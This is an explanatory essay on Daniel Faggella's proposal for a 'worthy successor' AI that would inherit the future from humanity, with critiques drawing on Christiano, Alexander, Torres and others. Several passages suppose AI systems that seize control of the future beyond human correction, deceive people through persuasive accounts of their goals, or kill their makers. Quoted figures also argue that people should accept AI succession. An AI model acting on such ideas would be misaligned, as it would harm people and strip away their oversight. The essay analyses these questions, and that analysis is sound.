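# The "worthy successor": the proposal that AI should be built to inherit the future from humanity

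## What it means to speak of a successor to humanity

A "worthy successor" is an AI mind so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it, and not humanity, determine the future of life. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, who coined the term, holds that people should aim to build one. On his podcast, *The Trajectory*, he asks, "What should be the trajectory of intelligence beyond humanity?" Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that in New York in September 2025 he suggested that conscious experience may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and asked whether people should let machines carry it much further than humans can, if machines could do so.

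Faggella is the founder and chief executive of Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research, a market research and publishing firm. According to the interview *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, he has questioned nearly 1,000 AI leaders. He came to the subject through positive psychology, the study of what makes lives go well, as he discussed with the journalist Robert Wright in *AI After Us* (Wright and Faggella, 2026). The worthy successor was already a separate topic in *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024), an interview for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies.

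### A different question from alignment

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can match or exceed people at almost any mental task, though definitions vary. *AGI And Decoding Destiny* quotes OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because this definition is about performance, a system could meet it without having any experiences or wanting anything that a person would admire.

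Faggella does not expect humanity to stay in charge for long once such systems exist. Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* reports that he told the TechTarget podcast people would probably "fade out" fairly soon after AGI. He doubted that they would have much control over the process, but thought they might arrange "a nice way of bowing out". Someone could accept this forecast and dread it. The worthy successor proposal adds that some ways of losing the lead would be good and that people should work toward them.

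Most AI safety research, by contrast, assumes that people will remain in a position to give AI systems instructions. Its central problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals and values that people intend it to have. If a company asks an AI to run its laboratory, for example, an alignment researcher wants to know whether the system is really trying to do what the company wants, whether it would still do so when nobody is watching, and whether people could correct it if it went wrong.

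A successor to humanity, unlike a tool, would be a mind whose own aims determine what happens and whom no human can overrule. Obedience is then of little use as a standard for what such a mind should be like, since it would have nobody left to obey. One has to ask whether its aims are good, whether its existence is good for it, and whether anything people care about would survive in what it does.

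Whether an AI obeys its makers and whether it would bring about a good future are separate questions. A perfectly obedient AI could still help to end humanity if the people it obeys do not mind that outcome. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, fears an economy in which obedient machines gradually take over every industry because enough of their owners tolerate the result. An AI could also ignore its makers' wishes and yet fill the universe with lives well worth living. The definition of alignment does not rule this out, though much of the dispute over successors is about whether it is realistic.

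### Successionism and its two kinds

The view that AI should, or at least may, take humanity's place is usually called successionism, a name Critch gave it in 2024 "for lack of a better term". He meant the name as a warning and applied it broadly, including to people who think humanity deserves to go, people who see AI systems as their children, and people who care more about a short-term goal than about who is alive afterward.

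Later writers have mostly used the word for a set of beliefs. Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, describes ideologies that present the replacement of humanity by AI as desirable, heroic or inevitable. It is easy to move from predicting this replacement to endorsing it. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* reports that Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning, has called the succession to AI inevitable and has said that people should not resist it. The second claim does not follow from the first, since people who know that they will die still go to the doctor and care about when and how they die.

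Critics of successionism distinguish two levels of it. One, *control successionism*, is the view that AI rather than human judgment should steer the future, whether or not humans survive. In a mild form, it might mean only replacing some slow and corruptible institutions with machine-run ones. In its strong form, people would stop making the important choices, perhaps even about their own lives. Teslo (2026) writes in *Handing over humanity* that many people in San Francisco regard yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes available. One employee of a large AI laboratory told Teslo that he would not choose this future, but that he saw no other and that it was better than everyone dying. He is resigned to AI control, whereas a control successionist in the full sense would think that AI *ought* to rule. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*,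 Williams (2026) uses a newer word, "handoverism", for nearly the same belief.

*Experiential successionism* is the view that a world in which only AIs have experiences could be as good as a human one, or better. Truthdig describes an example from the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues that if people become able to make artificial creatures with better lives than their own, they should engineer their own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to those creatures. His argument depends on the quality of the lives, so it would still apply if humans kept making the decisions until the end.

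A person can hold the control view without the experiential view, or the reverse. Someone might want an AI to govern a world full of happy humans but think a world without humans would be worthless. Another person might think digital minds could live splendid lives and still insist that humans decide, slowly, whether to create them. Faggella's proposal is a control view, since he defines a worthy successor as one that people would want to *determine* the future. His forecast that humanity will fade out also pulls the proposal toward the experiential view, because if people disappear, whatever value the future holds has to lie in the minds that come after them.

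### Becoming posthuman, or being replaced

Transhumanism, an older movement, also looks forward to the end of humanity as it now exists, and reporters often confuse the two. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve or extend human beings, through much longer lives, better minds and eventually "uploading", the transfer of a person's mind to a computer. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) discusses a 2025 interview in which the investor Peter Thiel expressed a typical form of this wish. Asked whether the human race should survive, Thiel hesitated for some time and then said yes. He added that people should be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

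*Posthuman* describes a being or a future that has moved beyond present humanity. A person who gradually adds to their own mind over several centuries might become posthuman, and so might their descendants. An AI built from scratch in a data center would also be posthuman, but no human would have turned into it. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, uses this difference to distinguish transhumanists, who want future beings to be transformed versions of people, ideally of themselves, from successionists, who are content with new machines that displace people "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Torres counts OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a transhumanist because Altman has argued that people must merge with machines to survive.

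Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of both groups, thinks the difference matters much less than it seems. Torres's first argument is that once posthumans ran the world, unaltered humans would be useless to them and still use up resources, so they would soon be gone on either path. This assumes that posthumans would keep only what is useful to them, but whether they would depends on what they valued, which is in dispute. Torres's second argument, about language, is harder to answer. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) argues that "human extinction" has several meanings, which can lead to conflicting verdicts about which future is best. The philosopher Toby Ord treats extinction as a catastrophe to prevent, but Truthdig also quotes him as writing that "forever preserving humanity as it now is may also squander our legacy". These positions are consistent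 if "humanity" includes posthuman descendants. On that usage, every member of *Homo sapiens* could die without humanity going extinct, and a reader who took the word in its everyday sense would badly misunderstand what Ord wants to save.

There is no agreed point at which an enhanced human becomes something else. *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* suggests a rough test: whether a future civilization could still appreciate Shakespeare. If family, love and enmity had changed so much that the plays meant nothing, something would have been lost even if life continued. Because the test does not depend on a being's origins, an AI with no human ancestors might pass it and a much-altered human might fail. This complicates the question of what should succeed humanity, because biological descent is not enough to secure what people value and is not obviously required for it.

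### Three earlier versions

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced the image of AI as humanity's offspring in the title of his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In a 1989 article quoted by Truthdig, he "cheerfully" concluded that humanity had entered its final century, and he suggested ways to speed up the process. He argued that human genes had spent four billion years in an arms race with one another and had finally produced creatures able to build their own replacements. Machines would soon manage their own design and construction and would no longer need the human society that had created them. Moravec welcomed this as a "post-biological" life in which "the children of our minds" would flourish.

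The idea of a successor to humanity relies heavily on a comparison with children. Parents expect to be outlived, and good parents are glad when their children surpass them. But they also know roughly what a child will be like, and they have reason to think it will feel joy and grief much as they did. Moravec's account of how machines would come to reproduce themselves does not give the same assurance. The machines' descent from human work does not establish whether they would be worth making way for.

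In *A Cosmist Manifesto*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) presented a "practical philosophy for the posthuman age", which he hoped would help to "nurse us through the transition to our next phase of being". He wrote that he would shed no tears if more advanced minds later found the philosophy silly. He was also unsure whether some continuation of himself at that point would still regard itself as Ben Goertzel, which starts to blur the line between a transformed person and a successor. *Brief Comparison of Cosmism and Transfigurism* (Cannon, 2010) lists the claim that humans will merge with technology as the first of the ten "Cosmist Convictions" that Goertzel wrote with Giulio Prisco.

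Goertzel also endorsed panpsychism, the doctrine that everything that exists has some form of awareness. It comes first in the list that opens Goertzel (2010), in *Some Cosmist Principles*. Anyone who accepts the doctrine must also accept that a machine successor would have some awareness. But its experience might not be rich, pleasant, or worth more than a person's, and a standard for successors would need to cover all three.

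In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked when an AI that was *not* aligned with human wishes would still be morally valuable. He called an AI a "good successor" if one would rather hand it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. If extinction counts as zero and the aligned future as one, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must be expected to produce at least nine-tenths of the value of the future that people would have made with an aligned AI.

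Christiano did not think that AIs would meet this standard merely by being intelligent. He wrote that people who feel warmly about their AI descendants are picturing children but could just as well picture corporations, and that an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxies in pursuit of something like profit is not obviously good. He also distinguished between the claim that an AI's suffering matters and the claim that fulfilling its preferences would make the world better. The first is a reason to treat the AI decently, but only the second bears much on whether to give it the universe. He worried that people sympathetic to AIs would argue for the first claim and think they had shown the second.

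He did believe that some unaligned AIs would qualify. His main example, which he admitted was wildly impractical, was a civilization evolved in a computer simulation under Earth-like conditions and tested for its willingness to treat others well. If much the same process had produced these beings and humans, the golden rule would be a reason to trust them. Even so, he wanted people to build aligned AI if they could, because they could then keep thinking and still choose a successor later. A good unaligned successor was his "Plan B", which he guessed might recover about a quarter of the value that would otherwise be lost, though he said more thought could change his estimate to zero or to more than 90%.

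A later essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), takes up his question and suggests that many people undervalue unaligned AIs because they picture a caricature, the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The essay's evidence, a Twitter poll, is thin. Dropping the caricature also does not by itself raise the estimated value of these AIs much, because Christiano's automated corporation is not a paperclip maximizer and is still a poor candidate to inherit the world.

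### What Faggella adds

Compared with these predecessors, Faggella's contribution is partly a standard and partly a campaign. Moravec and Goertzel described a transition and welcomed it. Christiano's bet sets a bar for how good a successor must be, but doesn't list traits to look for. Faggella names the traits a mind would need to be worthy and treats creating such a mind as the purpose of building AGI, whereas Christiano treated unaligned successors as a fallback. The Trajectory describes his interview series as exploring "the kinds of posthuman intelligences that deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". The word "deserve" implies that a very powerful AI might take over without being worthy, so succession alone would not show that an AI was worthy.

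Faggella has also tried to get other people to work on the standard with him. His Worthy Successor series has at least 26 episodes, and Goertzel was the guest on the twenty-sixth. In 2025 Faggella brought the discussion to invitation-only symposia in San Francisco and New York. He also runs interviews on how governments might regulate AGI and on relations between the United States and China, with guests including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about uncontrollable AI.

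## What would make a successor worthy

Faggella's essay *A Worthy Successor: The Purpose of AGI* defines a worthy successor as an AI so capable and morally valuable that you would "gladly prefer" its rule to humanity's. Two people can accept this definition and imagine very different minds, because almost every part of it is open to interpretation, including capability, moral value and who "you" refers to.

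Capability is part of the definition because a mind that decides the future of life must be able to keep life going. A kind but weak AI might be unable to stop a large asteroid from destroying everything. Faggella's standard for capability is very high. In his May 2024 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he imagined an AI that could explain to him, in terms he could follow, ideas that no human would ever have found alone. It could also produce a spaceship out of thin air, or tuna tartare with a glass of wine. Its powers would seem as magical to people as human powers seem to a lemur.

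Moral value is harder to pin down, since the phrase has two meanings. It can mean that a being's life matters, so that hurting it is wrong and its death is a loss, or that the being is *good*, in that it treats others well and has decent aims. A cruel king with a rich inner life has moral value mainly in the first sense, and Faggella mostly seems to mean that sense. Sutner and Ajao quote a version of his definition in which the successor exceeds all of humanity in "capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value". The word in parentheses suggests that moral value follows from the other qualities. Taken literally, that would make any sufficiently powerful machine worthy, even a paperclip maximizer, and Faggella rejects this. In the 2024 interview he used the term "non-win" for an AI that consumed stars and did brilliant things but felt nothing and pursued one narrow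 goal.

"Gladly" excludes resignation, so the laboratory employee who spoke to Teslo had not found a worthy successor. "Prefer" requires something to compare the AI with, which the definition does not specify. According to an essay published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, the future is likely to be far from ideal by default, so handing it to AIs only has to beat that default. By this measure, a fairly mediocre AI could qualify. Far fewer would qualify if the alternative were the best future that people could make with obedient AI, the comparison Christiano used in his bet.

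The last part of Faggella's definition is about control of the future. Vox describes a worthy successor as an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. This goes further than Faggella's wording, because people could let an AI determine the future and go on living in it. But anyone who shares his forecast that humanity will fade out also has to judge a candidate as a replacement.

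### Whose preference counts

Faggella calls the idea "intentionally subjective". He expects other people to define a worthy successor differently, and he accepts that some will say there is no such thing. He has charted these differences in the Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix. Wood and Chace, hosts of the London Futurists podcast, describe it as a three-by-three grid, with the future people want along one side and the methods they would use to get there along the other. Faggella's three futures are "preservation", for people who want nothing beyond present humanity; "progression", for those who would accept strong AI and some enhancement as long as the result stays human and serves human ends; and "ascension", for those who hope intelligence will go as far beyond people as people have gone beyond sea snails.

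On the subjective reading, the "you" in the definition is whoever is reading it. The same AI could be worthy to someone who favors ascension and unworthy to someone who favors preservation, and neither would be mistaken. But everyone would be subject to the same outcome, and the definition has no rule for combining billions of preferences into one decision.

Yet Faggella keeps the word "deserve" in *Benjamin Bratton*, his notes to the thirtieth interview in the series. Whether a mind deserves something is a fact about the mind, and people can get it wrong. Suppose an AI has studied what moves people and describes its plans so beautifully that everyone is delighted to hand over control. They would prefer that it rule, but it might be lying. One of Faggella's own signs of worth raises this worry, because it is a conversation in which the AI explains its goals in a way he would find heartening.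 How anyone could check what it told him is a further problem. People could also make the opposite mistake and reject a worthy mind because it seemed strange.

A preference can also rest on a distinction that its holder would not defend. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten asked whether you would care about the future of a child you had adopted, and then whether you would care about the future of one you had built from electronic components and largely designed yourself. Someone who would care only about the adopted child cannot appeal to shared genes, since the adopted child does not share them either. They may have another reason, such as doubt that the electronic child feels anything, but then they are making a claim about what makes a being matter rather than stating a bare preference.

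One way to join the two readings is to ask what people would prefer if they knew all the relevant facts and had thought about them as well as possible. The Forethought essay points out that on many philosophical views, what is objectively valuable is simply what people would want after ideal reflection. A worthy successor would then be a mind people would gladly choose under those conditions, whatever they say now. This solves the problem of the persuasive liar. It works less well if people would still disagree after perfect reflection, and Faggella gives some reason to expect that. He told the Future of Life Institute that people's deepest views about humanity's place are not very rational, because nature and nurture push each person toward a conclusion that they then feel they have reached by reasoning. If he is right, better information may not lead the preservation and ascension camps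 to agree, and there may be no single answer about which minds deserve to rule.

### Consciousness

Faggella says a worthy successor must have two traits, consciousness and what he calls autopoiesis. He uses "consciousness" to mean having experiences at all, which he describes as an "internal movie". Without it, the successor's achievements would benefit no one unless other conscious beings were around.

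In 2024 he still expressed this as a leaning, saying that he would "bias" himself toward a conscious entity. He was unhappy that the science of consciousness had made so little progress while AI had "absolutely blasted off", because whether an entity is conscious would matter enormously if it were going to populate the galaxy. As a general rule, consciousness can't be quite enough by itself, since mice are presumably conscious and nobody wants them to run the future. But the title of The Trajectory's interview with the astronomer Martin Rees, "If they're conscious, we should step aside", implies that it is enough.

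Faggella hopes for experience that goes far beyond the human kind. Another of his signs of worth is that the AI could use a device connected to his brain to give him samples of its experiences, which would be as foreign to him as human experience is to a gerbil. This would show him how varied the AI's inner life was, but not necessarily that it was good, because a mind could have thousands of unfamiliar feelings and find most of them dreadful. Faggella has talked of posthuman minds living "infinitely blissfully beyond the status of man", so he clearly expects a happy successor, but neither of his two traits rules out a mind that is conscious and miserable.

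### Autopoiesis

In Faggella's use, autopoiesis is a mind's ability to keep evolving and to generate new kinds of experience and value. He explains why it matters with a story about a time when the only sense any organism had was a crude sight that told light from dark. Anyone who announced then that life had discovered everything would have missed flight, language and love. An organism that wanted only better eyesight would have missed them too. Faggella thinks that people who believe humans already know all the highest goods are making the same mistake, and much of his case for building a successor depends on this claim.

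The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis" in the early 1970s, from the Greek for "self-making", to describe what distinguishes living things from other systems. Their basic example was the cell. Chemical reactions inside a cell produce the molecules that make up its membrane, and the membrane holds the reactions together so they can keep producing those molecules. Everything in the cell may be replaced over time, but the pattern of organization stays the same.

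Faggella uses "autopoietic" in nearly the opposite sense from Maturana and Varela, since he wants a mind that changes. For them, reproduction and evolution were secondary. A mule is autopoietic even though it cannot have descendants, and so is a bacterium whose ancestors have hardly changed in a billion years, but neither generates new kinds of value. A brilliant AI might not be autopoietic in the biological sense if it ran on chips that people made and electricity that people supplied. It would come closer if it took over its own manufacture, as Moravec expected machines to do.

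The older vocabulary Faggella used in 2024 separates the two ideas better. He took two terms from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza: *conatus*, a thing's drive to go on existing, and *potentia*, all the powers with which it does so, such as a shell or speech. What Maturana and Varela described is close to conatus, while Faggella's autopoiesis is closer to the growth of potentia into new forms. He finds conatus in slime molds and in the bank JPMorgan, and he calls it amoral. A corporation can persist, grow and invent new products without feeling anything, much like Christiano's automated PepsiCo. So the drive to persist and expand cannot make a mind worthy, and Faggella needs the further claim that new powers tend to bring new *goods*. They have sometimes done so, but they have also made chemical weapons and torture possible.

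Autopoiesis also makes it hard for a worthy successor to stay worthy, because a mind that keeps producing new values may drop the ones for which people chose it. Faggella accepts this about concern for humans. He thinks it "unbearably unreasonable" to expect an AI's ways of valuing things to keep changing while one value, the happiness of "the monkeys", stays fixed. But the same reasoning applies to everything else such a mind cares about, including its own consciousness. It might find that experience slows it down and redesign itself to do without it. Under the definition, a successor is worthy if people would hand over the future to it, but by Faggella's account that mind will soon become a different one, which they have had no chance to judge.

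### Five test cases

A machine that endlessly proves theorems, designs new materials and composes music, but feels nothing, would fail Faggella's test for lack of consciousness. Strictly, it would also lack autopoiesis as he uses the word, but only because a machine with no experience cannot generate new kinds of experience for itself. This verdict looks right if the machine is alone in the universe. It looks less obvious if the machine spends its time making a galaxy of people and animals happy, because there is then plenty of value in the world outside the machine. Faggella's two traits describe a being whose own life would be worth having, whereas his definition of a worthy successor is about who should decide the future. An unfeeling caretaker might decide very well, and it is unclear why a good future would require the mind in charge to feel anything.

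The second case is a mind in perfect, unchanging bliss. It is conscious but will never experience anything new, so it fails the test of autopoiesis. *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?*, an essay about beings that stimulate their own pleasure directly, explains why someone might be unimpressed by such a mind. It describes an electrical switch with one position labeled "pleasure" and the other "pain". Hardly anyone would care which way the switch was set, so maximizing whatever a system counts as reward does not seem to be enough for value. The example is weaker against a mind whose bliss is real, because the switch presumably feels nothing. Someone who thinks that pleasure is the only good could say that if the bliss is already as great as it can be, further evolution would only risk spoiling it. One reply, drawn from Faggella's story about eyesight, is that no mind can know it has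 reached the top. The definition still doesn't settle whether a mind is worthy if it *could* keep evolving but, after considering its options carefully, decides to stay as it is.

The most troubling case is a mind that has both traits, a magnificent inner life and the ability to keep finding new forms of value, but has murdered everyone who built it. If moral value means that a being's life matters, the murders do not reduce the mind's moral value. Only the phrase "gladly prefer" could disqualify it, and whether the phrase does depends on the reader, since someone who cares enough about the new forms of value might accept the deaths. Faggella himself does not wish for a violent end to humanity. Asked about the treatment of humans, he said it could be another sign of worth, but he doubted how far anyone could trust it. He hopes for good treatment but does not make it one of the two traits.

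Faggella's interviewer, Gus Docker, suggested that an AI might spare humanity so that an even greater mind would one day spare it, just as kings might benefit from a tradition of letting their predecessors retire in peace. Faggella replied that such customs arise when they serve the interests of those who keep them, and that he did not know whether something so far beyond people would see any benefit. Even an AI that respected people and wanted them happy might connect something to their skulls and leave them contented, which is not what most people mean when they ask an AI to treat them well.

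Humans could also lose everything without being killed. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers artificial minds that benefit far more than humans do from the same resources. Even if they violated nobody's rights, they might have stronger moral claims to public aid and scarce resources, which would leave less for people. The world could become better from an impartial point of view while human interests suffered. A definition of "worthy" based only on the successor's traits cannot distinguish this outcome from a massacre, and many people would want to judge the two differently.

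The fourth case is an enhanced human civilization that uses AI as a tool. It has both traits, since its members are conscious and could go on evolving for as long as they liked. Whether it counts as a successor depends on whether "humanity" includes posthuman descendants. If it does, nothing has succeeded humanity and the definition does not apply. Otherwise, the civilization may be as worthy as any machine. Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, told Faggella's New York symposium that people could choose a future in which AI is just a tool that helps humans flourish. Faggella's notes for his interview with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describe a wiser civilization, powered by AI, as a successor in its own right. If such a civilization is possible, a person deciding whether to prefer an AI should compare the AI with that civilization, which is a much higher standard than humanity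 as it is today.

Suppose the future belongs to a million copies of one model, each conscious and able to grow. If the copies lead different lives and come to think differently, they may become something like a population. If they stay identical, the group has no more variety than a single copy, which counts against it as a source of new kinds of value. The definition describes a single intelligence, without specifying whether a million copies are one successor or a million, or whether a joy shared by a million identical minds is a million times as good as the same joy in one.

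### What Scott Alexander's list adds

Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, begins with two stories about a future that belongs to AIs. In the optimistic one, the AIs are like smarter people. Some merge with humans, and together they settle the galaxy, argue about politics, build monuments to great robots of the past, and make art that might baffle humans as *Ulysses* would baffle a caveman. In the pessimistic one, a paperclip maximizer kills everyone and spreads through the galaxy as a cloud of tiny machines that make no art and have no interest in philosophy. Alexander expects an outcome somewhere between the two, and his criteria are the differences that would lead him to call a future "basically fine" or "catastrophic".

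Alexander, like many people who think about this, puts consciousness first. He says that losing it from the universe forever might be a total loss, and he does not assume that intelligence guarantees it. If people are lucky, consciousness is a basic feature of processing information, and anything clever enough to outcompete them will be at least as conscious as they are. But it may belong to only a few of the useful ways of processing information, in which case a more efficient species without consciousness could replace a conscious one. This possibility is a good reason not to infer moral value from capability.

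Alexander would also be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly many separate individuals. He notes that millions of instances of GPT already exist, but he is unsure whether a society of them would be more like a nation or a hive mind. This condition applies to the million copies, which Faggella's definition does not address. Alexander does not say why separateness matters, but love, friendship and real argument all need at least two people. And if every mind in charge is the same, there is nobody to notice when it makes a mistake.

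Alexander's next criterion is whether the successor would have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Some of these would appear in almost any intelligent system, since even a paperclip maximizer has to study physics to build better machines, but others might not. If people make art largely to impress one another, an AI with a different sense of self might have no use for it, and music may be an accident of how the human brain is built. An AI that its makers had ruthlessly optimized for one goal could lose all of these. Autopoiesis overlaps with this criterion but concerns novelty in general, while Alexander wants pursuits that humans already recognize. That makes his version easier to apply, but also more exposed to Faggella's complaint about creatures who mistake their own highest goods for the highest goods there are. Alexander does, however, allow that the art might be incomprehensible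 to people.

Alexander's last question is whether humans and AIs will merge, and he answers, "not by default". People have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops, even when surgeons could have implanted some of them. For about ten years after the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess engines could beat engines alone, but after that the human added nothing. Alexander expects something similar for minds in general, with AIs on their own being better than any combination by the time real merging is possible. If so, the enhanced civilization in the fourth test case would have trouble keeping up with independent AIs and might not last in open competition, but that has no bearing on whether it would be the better heir.

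Alexander would be uneasy even about an AI that did well on every criterion, and he explains why by imagining an alien invasion. A fleet is approaching Earth, and intercepted messages show that the aliens plan to kill all humans and take the planet's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and are presumably conscious individuals with hopes of their own. Alexander thinks humans should still use any way they found to defeat them. He bets that even Google co-founder Larry Page, who once called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for siding with humans over digital life, would agree. Alexander does not consider this prejudice, just as he would not call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He argues that people have rights to life, liberty and property, and that aliens who mean to kill them are "not as superior to us as they think". He would be most willing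 to accept replacement by an AI that did not want to replace humans by force.

Alexander's condition addresses the case of the mind that kills its makers. Faggella's two traits describe what a mind is like from the inside, and a murderer can have both. Alexander also considers how the mind would come to power, and treats a willingness to kill for power as evidence that the mind is not as good as it appears. His condition helps less with the digital minds that would take up more and more of the world's resources without violating anyone's rights, because they could leave humans with very little without using force.

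## The argument that humanity should want to be surpassed

Faggella's reason for building a worthy successor is a theory he calls *axiological cosmism*, the view that intelligence exists to expand what is possible and valuable, and not only to serve human needs. Axiology is the part of philosophy that asks what is valuable and why. Filosofia's *Cosmism*, an encyclopedia entry on Russian thought, defines the older Russian movement called cosmism as a philosophy of "active evolutionism", in which the human mind can and must transform the laws of nature. Unlike the Russian cosmists, who put humans in charge of evolution, Faggella treats humans as one stage in it.

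Faggella usually argues through images and questions, but his case comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Conscious experience is what gives the world value.
2. Most possible value lies beyond human reach, just as human goods lie beyond the reach of a horseshoe crab.
3. Artificial minds could reach this value and spread it further than humans can.
4. People ought to promote value wherever it occurs.

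Therefore, the aim of AGI should be a worthy successor and not a permanent tool.

The premises are about which minds should exist, so they do not quite support a conclusion about which minds should be in charge. The argument also needs a claim about control.

### The torch and the flame

Vox reports that at the New York symposium, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it, and asked whether humanity is the best carrier. The image makes replacement sound like common sense, because nobody mourns a torch once its flame is burning somewhere else. But people do not carry their experiences the way a torch carries a flame. A woman's love for her brother cannot be moved into a machine, which could at most have a love of its own. Even a real torch can light another without going out, so passing on the flame would not require replacing humanity.

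Faggella has also described the flame in different ways. In 2024 he spoke to the Future of Life Institute about "the torch of life". By the 2025 symposium the flame was consciousness, and the notes to his newest interview series, Stewarding the Flame, include the question of what "flame" life possesses that non-life does not. The definition makes a large difference to the argument. Bacteria are alive and presumably feel nothing, so a galaxy full of bacteria would preserve the flame of life but contain no experience. A digital mind might have experiences without being alive in any sense a biologist would accept.

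In the 2024 interview, Faggella used the torch in an argument about survival. He asked his interviewer, Gus Docker, to imagine a chess game in which someone else is playing the black pieces. The opponent might be another species that humans will meet, or just nature, with its asteroids, supervolcanoes and swelling sun. He noted that humans could already deal with a small enough asteroid. But he thought that a stronger mind, able to live in many more environments, could keep the torch lit for much longer. It would be a poor outcome, in his view, if life ended in a thousand or two million years because people had chosen to stay weak.

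This argument does not require any goods higher than human ones. Someone who thinks nothing could be better than a human life still has reason to want human life protected from asteroids. But it is an argument for a strong protector, which might be a tool. It also gives no reason to hurry. The sun will probably take about a billion years to make Earth too hot for complex life, while many AI researchers think a badly made AI could kill everyone this century. Faggella seems to agree that there is no hurry. When Docker asked whether his view implied a race to build superintelligence, he answered, "Not at all."

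### What Faggella takes from Spinoza and Nietzsche

Faggella's other argument to Docker, about exploring the good, relies on the two terms he borrowed from Spinoza, *conatus* (the drive to persist) and *potentia* (the powers a being uses to do so). Living things develop new powers because they are trying not to die, and these powers make new aims possible. Faggella pointed out that a sea snail could not have goals that Docker might value, such as creative work, romantic love and giving back to a community. He argued that if every good people prize became possible only when some new power appeared, then powers ought to go on growing.

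Spinoza gives this some support. In the *Ethics* he defined joy as a passage to greater perfection and connected it with an increase in a being's power to act. But he measured that increase by the being's own nature. In the preface to the fourth part, he wrote that a horse is destroyed as much by turning into a man as by turning into an insect. He would presumably have thought the same about a human who turned into something else, and an AI that replaces humans was never human in the first place. Spinoza also held that people judge a thing to be good because they want it, not the other way around. That is hard to reconcile with a scale of value that ranks sea snails, humans and future machines.

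Docker noticed a related difficulty, which is that if every being tries above all to persist, a civilization that isn't biased toward its own values looks unlikely to last. Faggella replied that this drive, conatus, is indeed "the king", but that a society also needs balance, since one that never changes how it eats, drinks or dresses will do badly too. This is a good reason for a society to keep innovating, but it doesn't give a being whose deepest drive is to persist any reason to welcome its own replacement.

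Faggella needs an ideal, and Friedrich Nietzsche supplies one. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, the prophet Zarathustra calls man a rope stretched between animal and overman, and says man is great because he is a bridge and not a goal. He adds that man will be to the overman what the ape is to man, a laughingstock. Faggella similarly describes humanity as a point on a line, with other forms of life before and after it. But Nietzsche's overman is something for people to become by overcoming themselves and creating their own values, and a company that builds a superior mind has not overcome anything in itself. Zarathustra also teaches that people gave things their value to preserve themselves, so Nietzsche, like Spinoza, is an awkward ally for anyone who believes that value is the same for everyone.

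### Does all value come from experience?

Many people will accept the premise that conscious experience gives the world its value. A universe of only rocks seems neither good nor bad, and seems to start mattering when something in it can feel pain or pleasure. The premise explains why Faggella rejects an unconscious successor, however intelligent.

Agency and beauty are other candidates for the ultimate good. *In the infinite game there is no win condition*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, derives what is good from what is good for agents. It takes this to be more agency, meaning more options to choose from. On this view, things could go well or badly even for "blindminds", agents that are not sentient, and valuing consciousness is a choice that an agent makes. *An Axiology of Aesthetics for Existential Risk* questions the assumption, common in writing about threats to humanity's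 survival, that the ultimate good is individuals' experience of well-being. If beauty has value of its own, a dead planet with magnificent canyons might be worth something even if nobody ever saw it.

Faggella does not always treat experience as fundamental. One of his essays is titled *Potentia – The Morally Worthy "Stuff"*, and in the 2024 interview he described consciousness as one of the things that emerged as life's powers grew, along with sight and flight. If powers are what matter morally, experience is one valuable power among many, and a mind that lost it but gained a hundred others might be an improvement. Faggella would not want to say this about his successor, so he probably needs to treat experience as fundamental.

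Even someone who values experience above all else may not want more of it. The philosopher David Pearce, whom Faggella interviewed in September 2026, thinks that the pleasure-pain axis reveals a measure of disvalue built into the world, and that humanity's overriding duty is to phase out suffering in all living things. He would replace it with "gradients of bliss", states that are all pleasant but still carry information about what is better or worse. People can dread death and grieve for friends in ways a crab cannot, so a posthuman mind might be capable of torments that people cannot imagine. Anyone with Pearce's priorities would want to rule these out before pursuing higher forms of experience.

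### Who ranks the goods?

People are sure that their lives, with music, friendship and mathematics, are better than a horseshoe crab's life of mud, food and mating. Faggella asks them to consider how they would compare with other possible minds. It would be very surprising if, of all the minds that could exist, those that happened to evolve on the African savanna had already found everything worth having. He told Docker it would be hard to claim with a straight face that people had reached the limit of what is good.

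This shows that *some* goods are probably beyond human reach. The premise is the much stronger claim that *most* possible value is. Faggella supports the stronger claim by pointing to the past, where each new power brought new goods, but humans are judging that history, and they are the ones who ended up with those powers. A bat could argue equally well that life progressed slowly toward echolocation. Almost any species that could write its own history would find that the traits it cares about came late, and would see a progression with itself at the top.

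It is difficult to find anyone qualified to judge the ranking. John Stuart Mill judged whether one pleasure was higher than another by asking people who knew both and accepting what all or almost all of them preferred, but nobody has been both a crab and a human. A posthuman mind that remembered being human would come closer to meeting Mill's condition, but whatever changed it would also have changed its standards. If doctors gave someone fentanyl for long enough, that person would keep choosing it, but this would not show that the drug was better than what it replaced. People do sometimes change in ways they were right to want, as when they learn to love difficult music, but in those cases they were usually open to the change beforehand, for reasons they could already partly understand.

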